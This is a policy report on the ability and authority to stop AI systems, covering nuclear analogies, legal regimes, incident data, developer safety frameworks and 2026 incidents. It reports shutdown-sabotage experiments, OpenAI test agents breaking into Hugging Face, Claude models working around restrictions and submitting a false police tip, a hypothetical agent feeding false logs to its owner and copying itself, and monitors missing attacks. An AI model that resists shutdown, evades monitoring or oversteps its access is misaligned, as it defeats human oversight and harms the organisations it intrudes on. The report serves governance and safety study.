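If officers lean towards delegation largely because their job is to keep weapons ready, then people's views on stopping AI should also depend on their jobs. Those who have to keep a service running will mostly notice the damage from false stops, such as lost customers, cancelled operations or a failed mission, while those who have to answer for harm will mostly fear missed stops. Armed forces that want a weapon ready may therefore lean towards "always", in nuclear terms, on firing it and "never" on stopping it. They would want to hold the power to fire it and would resist anyone else's power to switch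 it off.

A person's position in the organisation also matters, but it mainly affects who they think should hold the power to stop an AI system. People at the centre tend to trust the centre, while people at the edge tend to think they can see the situation better. Combining the two factors gives four likely preferences.

| | At the centre | At the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Job: keep a service running** | The head office of a hospital group that schedules surgery with AI wants stops to be rare and to need its approval | The manager of one hospital's operating theatres wants nobody outside the building to be able to cut the system off |
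| **Job: prevent harm** | A national safety regulator wants a switch that works everywhere | A security engineer who finds an AI agent breaking into the company's network wants to stop it first and report it afterwards |

This is an inference from the nuclear record and a few other cases, not a published finding. Some expert opinion fits it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting a system down hurts operations and competitiveness.

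Other evidence fits the argument less well. Washington's transit authority was trying to prevent harm but still feared false stops, and it kept quiet about its buttons because a sudden stop could injure riders. So people who answer for harm will fear missed stops only if they think that letting the system run is the greater danger. Airline pilots also fit poorly. They have a very strong personal interest in avoiding a crash, yet a study that Perez cites found that they break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so every time. Perhaps the immediate task of landing outweighs that interest, or perhaps they have learned from experience that most bad approaches end safely.

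Many organisations also have both jobs. A company that runs an AI service wants it to stay up but may have to pay for the damage it does, so which way the company leans will depend on whether downtime or damage would cost it more, and which cost would come sooner.

We should not expect armed forces to oppose every kind of stop. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, argues that human commanders at every level must keep the capacity to "terminate action" by military AI. A commander could agree with that and still object to a vendor or civilian agency holding the switch, for the same reason that officers objected to locks whose codes somebody else held.

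No published work appears to apply Feaver's distinction to the power to stop AI systems. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* is probably the closest study of AI, but it is about nuclear forces. Johnson suggests that an authoritarian government that fears a coup might automate its nuclear weapons so that only a small circle of trusted officials needs to be involved. AI would then be a tool of assertive control over the weapons, but this would not settle who could stop the AI.

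Feaver has extended the nuclear ideas to cyber conflict. He and Geers think the always/never dilemma is weaker there because the effects of an attack are often temporary and sometimes quickly reversible. They expect any pre-delegation to be for defence. Defenders can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, and the people who run computer networks already have the authority and ability to do so. Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Feaver and Geers also note that cyber attacks can move too fast even for a local commander, so defenders may have to authorise an automatic response in advance. The same is probably true of some AI stops.

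### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a warhead, which does nothing to defeat its lock, an AI system might resist being stopped. Perez reviews experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models that were leading or recent in 2025. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when they were told to allow the shutdown. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's message.

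These situations were artificial, and a test using realistic, harmless scenarios found a much lower rate of resisting shutdown, about 16%. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 got past real controls, but they were escaping a test environment, not refusing an order to stop. Still, the possibility that a model could resist changes what "always" requires. A nuclear planner has to worry about enemies, broken equipment and disobedient people, but an attempt to stop an AI system could fail even if the equipment works and everyone obeys. A model might also hide the evidence that would have persuaded someone to order the stop.

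Perez proposes putting the stop control where the model cannot reach it. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the account carries out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model produces.

This makes the second difference more important, because the outside controls often belong to several companies. A president can appoint and dismiss the commanders who hold nuclear weapons, but no single chain of command covers the firms that supply the model, the servers and the tools. An earlier example is the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but only as volunteers. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to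 do anything they didn't want to do".

Even a successful stop may halt only part of the activity because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, other people and systems may already have acted on what the AI produced. Vermeer says that cutting off one system may be as easy as unplugging a cable, but doing it worldwide is almost impossible. A president who withholds a launch order, by contrast, doesn't have to track down the weapons around the world.

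The harm from stopping a system also depends on its use. In peacetime, a nuclear weapon that does not fire hurts nobody, so "fail safe" clearly means not firing. A chemical plant can be more dangerous during a sudden shutdown than while it is running, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. American workplace safety law therefore allows for an orderly shutdown even when a court has halted work because of an imminent danger. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would similarly have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

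Mistakenly stopping a chatbot that helps people write letters is a nuisance, but someone can usually undo it, so there is little reason to reserve the power to stop it for a central authority. An AI system that controls a chemical plant probably needs trained operators on site who can shut the process down in the right order. A distant official or a passer-by could not safely do this.

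## Who is able to stop an AI system today, and who is allowed to?

The companies that build, host and run AI systems have nearly all the ability to stop them. Governments have little authority to order a stop, and most of that authority covers whether a company may sell or offer a system, not whether a running system must halt. The authority and the ability to stop an AI system usually belong to different organisations, whereas in nuclear states authority and ability are held at different levels of the same organisation.

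### The levels at which someone can intervene

A running AI agent depends on a model and on a program that turns the model's output into actions. It also depends on the servers that run both, the network that connects them and the electricity supply. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the ways of stopping a system into "intervention levels", from hardware to software. The "intervention owner" at each level is whoever has technical control there, which may be a company that had no part in making the system.

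Each level allows both narrow and broad stops. A network company can block one internet address for a while, or cut the connections between many addresses. Data centre staff can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A broad stop is more likely to stop the AI system completely, but it also disrupts people who had nothing to do with the incident.

Perez and Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, name the likely owners. Together the three accounts give roughly this picture:

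| Level | Who can usually act | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What may keep going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application (the program that acts on the model's output) | The operator or its cloud company | Cut access to one tool | Shut down the program's server | The program may switch to another tool or start again elsewhere |
| Model access | The developer | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Instructions already issued, and copies on other companies' servers |
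| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | Block one address | Cut every connection to a site | Traffic on any route they missed |
| Data centre | The company that runs it | Switch off a few servers | Shut the building down | Copies in other buildings |
| Chip | The data centre now; the chip maker or a regulator if chips had built-in controls | Disconnect one chip | Refuse permission to many chips at once | Copies on other chips |
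| Electricity grid | The utility or grid operator | None | Cut power to the site | Anything on backup power |

Regulators can use export controls to limit who buys advanced chips, but these controls don't let anyone switch off a chip already in use. Manufacturers would have to build that ability into the hardware, as in Nitzberg's idea of a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission.

Stopping an AI system at one level often leaves something running at another. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that very powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. If the developer stops the model from producing output, the program using it may still carry out the instructions it already has. If the operator shuts down the program, the model keeps running for everyone else. Cutting the power may destroy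 the logs that investigators need.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, and notes that the Hugging Face intrusion revealed another. The OpenAI agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing the store would have been another way to interrupt them, but no law he surveyed covers such channels.

The best level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues note that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the person's access or internet address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad stops, which companies would have to coordinate. Whoever gives the order must know where the activity is coming from and which measure would end it with the least disruption. They must also know who is responsible for that measure, how to reach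 them, and how to check that it worked.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that such controls depend on companies deciding before an emergency how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer".

### What the law says about stopping

Perez thinks any arrangement for stopping a dangerous technology has to settle four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

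An escalator's emergency button stops the steps, anyone may press it, a trapped shirt is enough evidence to justify pressing it, and a passer-by can recognise the danger as well as an engineer can. With an AI agent, all four points are open to dispute. It may be unclear which company or agency has the right to halt the agent, and the evidence may be in logs that the agent could have altered. The developer usually knows most about what the model can do, but it also has a financial interest in keeping the model running.

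The first two questions correspond to stop ability and stop authority. The other two matter because authority is not much use to an official who cannot get the evidence or must rely on the company's account of it.

Perez checked forty instruments for governing AI against these questions, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain a binding stopping requirement of any kind: the European Union's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. What the seven cover is more informative than the proportion, which doesn't mean much because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and several of the forty had not taken effect when he counted them.

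Only the EU act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law deal with stopping a running system. The others apply to a service or to someone's use of it. Under California's law, for example, if a licensee alters an AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system, which continues to run for everyone else. Bills that would give American officials broader power have not become law.

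Perez found no instrument in force that covers the servers an AI system runs on, their chips or their power supply. A stop at these levels depends least on the system's cooperation.

### The European Union and Korea

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which operates it. The provider is often but not always the developer. Article 14(4)(e) applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in employment and education. The provider must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define.

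Article 26(5) requires the operator to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system's use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

This is a delegative arrangement, since the people closest to the system have both the stop button and the duty to suspend use. But they can suspend only their own use. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault in a diagnostic system can turn it off on its own wards, but has no say in whether other hospitals keep using it. The operator also has to judge whether the risk is serious enough to suspend use, although it can't inspect the model and checks the system against instructions the provider wrote.

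No public authority may press the Article 14 stop button. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within a deadline of up to fifteen working days, and can take measures themselves if the company fails to act. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so regulators can eventually use these powers to stop a running system. The powers are better suited to dealing with a defective product than to stopping an agent that is already breaking into a network.

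The Act can also place the duty to correct or disable a high-risk system on a company less able to do so than the one that trained the underlying model. A company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its legal provider. The company that trained the model may still run it on its own servers, but its duty to the new provider is then to supply information and technical access, mainly so that the new provider can show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires companies to notify one another and the authorities, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

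Korean law gives the central government more authority. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez counts this as one of only two risk-based triggers in his survey that don't leave the regulated company to decide whether the trigger has been met.

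The weakness is in the ability to stop a system. The minister of science may publish standards for emergency shutdown and recommend them to companies, but can't require anyone to build a shutdown function. A company without one could presumably argue that it has good cause for not using it. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because so many agency heads share it and none has special staff or procedures for it.

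Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. The minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation, and the law mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into it. Under Vietnam's simpler law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the competent agencies can order a suspension or recall when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility he found.

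### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database gives some evidence of how AI systems are stopped in practice. In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the oldest from 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

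Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. He registered his method for settling the models' disagreements before he applied it to the whole set, and he decided many of the difficult cases himself.

The 80% or so in which nothing stopped the system amounts to 972 incidents. The stops in the other 241 came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
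|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was producing racist posts, and in 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The built-in cut-off, which most people picture when they hear "kill switch", was the rarest kind of stop. It may become more common, as OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios.

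These counts depend on a fine distinction between cases that look similar. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a stop, even though one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. A Silicon Valley shopping mall took its security robots out of service days after one ran into a small child, but this does not count as a stop because the harm was already complete. Some of the 241 stops came after people had already been harmed.

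The models found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126.

American courts relied for years on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in bail and sentencing decisions while critics documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing it and the authority to suspend it if necessary.

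The missing element varied widely with the kind of harm. It was legal in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of societal harm and 83% of informational harm, such as deepfakes and defamation, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm and 14% of cases involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Somebody could usually have acted against a deepfake, but nobody had the authority to make them. An order to stop a car or a robot would usually have been useless because nobody had built a stop that could work in time.

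The legal share is the weakest of these results. Perez instructed the models to treat the spread of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to take it down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those were technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. In his own test, Perez changed only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models, which lowered the share to 68%. He also acknowledges that it isn't technically feasible to screen such content reliably before it spreads, so a reader could fairly count many of these cases as technical.

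"Missing authority" is also hard to define, because an operator that could have switched off its own system, but had no legal duty to, arguably had a stop available. The two models' labels differed on whether a stop was available or merely possible in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, which works against his thesis.

The finding about agentic systems rests on 35 incidents. Thirty of them had a technical gap, and these involved fifteen vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. The finding therefore mostly concerns vehicles and robots, and provides little evidence about software agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a San Francisco police officer who had pulled it over in 2022.

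In 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only 60%. Perez reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed five, so agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable. That share would have risen to about 86% if Perez had settled the contested cases the other way. However, the database probably misses many stops that came in time.

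### Pulling the plug

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to stop an AI system, though people often assume the government could do this as a last resort.

They were concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, where the companies involved cannot or will not act. They were not considering the gravest emergencies, in which officials might simply disregard the law. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It feeds its owner false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

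Most of the easier ways to stop the agent fail here. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Cancelling the agent's passwords doesn't work either, because it has created others that nobody has listed. The data centre's managers could shut the machines down, but they may be unwilling or out of reach, and a court order to compel them takes time. To cut the site off from the internet, officials would have to reach every company that carries its traffic, using legal powers that are unsuited to the purpose, untested or both.

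Cutting power from the grid is the last resort, and it may not work. Data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also need to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites could host a dangerous system, and they are smaller and harder to spot. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

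They state their conclusion a little more cautiously in the paper's subtitle, saying that the authorities "cannot count on" a fast shutdown. That wording is probably better, since a judge might move quickly or a utility might agree to help without an order. If the companies don't act voluntarily, the authors think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. They add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

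## Would AI developers stop their own systems in time?

AI developers have been fairly willing to stop their own research once they knew something had gone wrong, but they have been slow to notice. In July 2026, another company halted an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about it. Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip one of its models had sent to the police. Both cases came from the companies' own testing and internal use, so neither shows whether a developer would cut off paying customers, which is probably the harder decision.

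### Why a developer might hesitate

A company's losses from a stop depend on what it is stopping. Halting one suspicious job in a research cluster wastes some computing time. Withdrawing a model that businesses have built into their products cuts off revenue at once, and the customers may go to a rival. Pausing the training of the next model doesn't reduce sales today, but the company may lose its lead.

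Fear of losing the lead has already changed Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

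Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. This may well be true, but every developer can use the same argument to justify not pausing. The argument also mainly concerns training and releasing new models. If an agent is breaking into a hospital's network, the behaviour of rival companies is no reason to let it continue.

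Developers also have reasons to stop early. They may face lawsuits or fines for the harm their systems do, and a public failure can frighten customers and regulators. These costs are uncertain and tend to come later than the revenue lost by stopping. Developers' own tests can also give them the earliest warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company's tests of an unreleased model called Astra could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability, a conclusion the company had reached only the night before.

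Perez reports that 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 calling for an international capacity to pace AI development deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and in September proposed coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his idea the same day. Perez points out that these proposals concern the speed of development and don't settle how anyone would stop a system that is already operating.

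The employees most likely to favour a stop are those whose job is to prevent harm, and OpenAI has lost several of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other senior figures among recent departures. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

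### Who may halt training, release or a running model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, jointly make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rival models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

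Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly take over AI research from people. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, it will wait until it can too. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

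OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is firmer, requiring OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. For hacking, "Critical" roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. The chief executive's office appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

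| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on development and release | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| When the company must delay development | When it has a clear lead, or when all close rivals can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match | When a model reaches a Critical capability and adequate safeguards don't yet exist |
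| How far rivals' conduct can justify going ahead | It can support a decision to proceed, with approval from the board and the trust | It can justify weaker safeguards, if OpenAI announces the change, stays stricter than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Who may halt a model already running | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own governance bodies decide whether to release a model with a dangerous capability. They can approve the release only if they accept the argument that the model is safe enough.

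Astra was the first serious test of OpenAI's rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued some Astra training under stricter security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

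The rule had some effect, since OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delay. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards would be adequate and when work could resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. According to Axios, market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

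All these rules work best before release, when a model stays inside the company unless somebody approves its release and a cautious official can prevent harm by withholding consent. After release, the model keeps running unless somebody acts, so rules about approval do little to help if the company fails to stop a model it should stop.

Perez found that none of the companies' frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. This is right in that none names anyone with the authority to do so, although OpenAI has some related procedures. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it must review them. If a severe risk develops quickly, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, response teams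 may also "mitigate and contain" incidents. This could include switching off a model, but the framework doesn't specify who could order that, or on what evidence.

Anthropic's policy has even less on emergencies. It requires risk reports every three to six months and gives employees a protected way to report violations. An engineer who saw a released model doing serious damage could report a breach of the policy, but the policy does not identify who could take the model offline.

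Practice also matters, because people who have never carried out a shutdown may hesitate or make mistakes. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favor of having specialists continuously attack its systems to find weaknesses. Those attacks may reveal that a safeguard fails, but they don't necessarily prepare managers to make a costly decision quickly.

AI developers can withdraw a released model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users, but it did so in response to a government order.

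### Who could overrule a stop

Safety staff at OpenAI can recommend stopping a model, but the chief executive can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board can then review that decision, but only the full board can reverse it. The same power would let the board restart a model that the chief executive had stopped, so whether it makes a stop more likely depends on the directors' views.

Anthropic has a more unusual structure, which Fortune described in October 2026 when the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

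If Amodei withdrew a profitable model and investors objected, public shareholders could do very little, because they could neither outvote the founders nor choose most of the directors. The directors could press Amodei to reverse the decision, but most of them would have been chosen by trustees with no direct stake in the share price. A decision to stop a model is therefore well protected against investors who want the revenue back.

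The structure gives much less protection if Amodei is the one who refuses to stop. The responsible scaling officer could withhold approval from later decisions about the model and take the matter to the board, but Anthropic has no published procedure for a disagreement between the two. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, who then have about 30 days to comment. The trust could also elect different directors, who might replace Amodei, but that would take even longer. None of these routes would help much against an agent that was already causing harm.

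The founders' position is also ambiguous. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken the financial motive to keep a dangerous model running, and they can do this without losing voting control. But they may want the company to succeed for other reasons. Their voting control ends once the holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow it to be amended.

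### Two incidents at developers in 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack, according to investigations that Perez cites. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion as it happened and traced it only four days later.

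Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI's agents, but it could act on its own systems without it and had good reason to act quickly. OpenAI had the authority and the ability to stop the agents at their source, but it didn't know they needed to be stopped because its monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would have put its research ahead of stopping them if it had known.

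OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face incident it immediately paused its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It told reporters that the safeguards it announced in August were not a direct reaction to the incident, though the incident had made them more urgent.

OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, Axios reports. That would have been ample time to stop the test. However, the company made this judgement after studying the attack. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

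Anthropic's case was less dramatic but took longer to come to light. On 9 October 2026 the company reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

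Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it is willing to accept false stops in research. The suspension presumably slowed some research, but it didn't interrupt any customer's service.

Better monitoring may not close the gap completely. In work on the risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic tested an automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitor would miss real ones. They do show that a developer could be willing to stop its system and still not receive the warning.

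### Making a stop the default

When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI now expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This is a form of pre-delegation to the staff on duty, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. That is useful because one of the three teams is responsible for the research that a pause would interrupt. But the published rule doesn't specify which team's decision stands if the teams disagree, or what happens if they fail to act.

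The procedure may still be too slow for some attacks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity, so with another 30 minutes for the decision, an agent might continue for about an hour. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November the company was nevertheless monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

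Carrying out the decision now takes much less time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay arises because servers briefly store recent permissions. Depending on the risk, the monitoring system can alert staff or pause a job itself.

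Control Room is also designed to fail safe. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it works again. An attacker could exploit this to cause a false stop, but the main loss would be research time. The same design would be riskier for a public service that hospitals or utilities depend on. OpenAI runs its public models on separate infrastructure and says it can already take them down.

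Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would require models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. The Next Web reported that, under his proposal, an authorised person should always be able to stop such a model in the middle of a task.

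Nadella's proposal covers the running models that the safety frameworks mostly leave out. It guarantees the ability to stop them, but somebody still has to choose who is authorised to do so. A security engineer would probably stop a model that behaves suspiciously sooner than a sales director dealing with a major customer would.

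## How would governments use a power to stop AI systems?

Governments are not consistently as cautious as the nuclear literature expects civilians to be. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a weakness the company considered minor. Three months later the president dismissed calls to slow AI development as a conspiracy. The record is short and mostly American, but it suggests that a government may be quite willing to stop one company's model but very reluctant to restrain its national industry.

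### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

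The government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

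The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The fullest account of the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, quoted in the legal scholar Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and described the export controls as a last resort.

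Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had led to no harm. It later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including an older and much smaller Claude model and China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. It also argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so a government that applied this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but it named the models, so officials could repeat the tests. If the results are right, the order denied attackers very little. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, consider both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. However, Amazon had little reason to exaggerate the problem, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. And if Sacks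 is right about the earlier request, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order.

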